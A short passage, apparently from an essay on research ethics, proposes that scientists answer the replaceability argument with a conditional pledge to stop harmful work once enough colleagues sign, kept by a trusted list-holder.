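Scientists who can talk to one another can answer much of the replaceability argument with a conditional pledge. Each of the 150 physicists in the example could promise to stop if at least 50 others promise the same. The promise takes effect only when enough people have signed to halt the work, so nobody has to give up a job in a protest that changes nothing. They would still need someone trustworthy to hold the list, since an employer who wanted to break the pledge could use the first few names on it.
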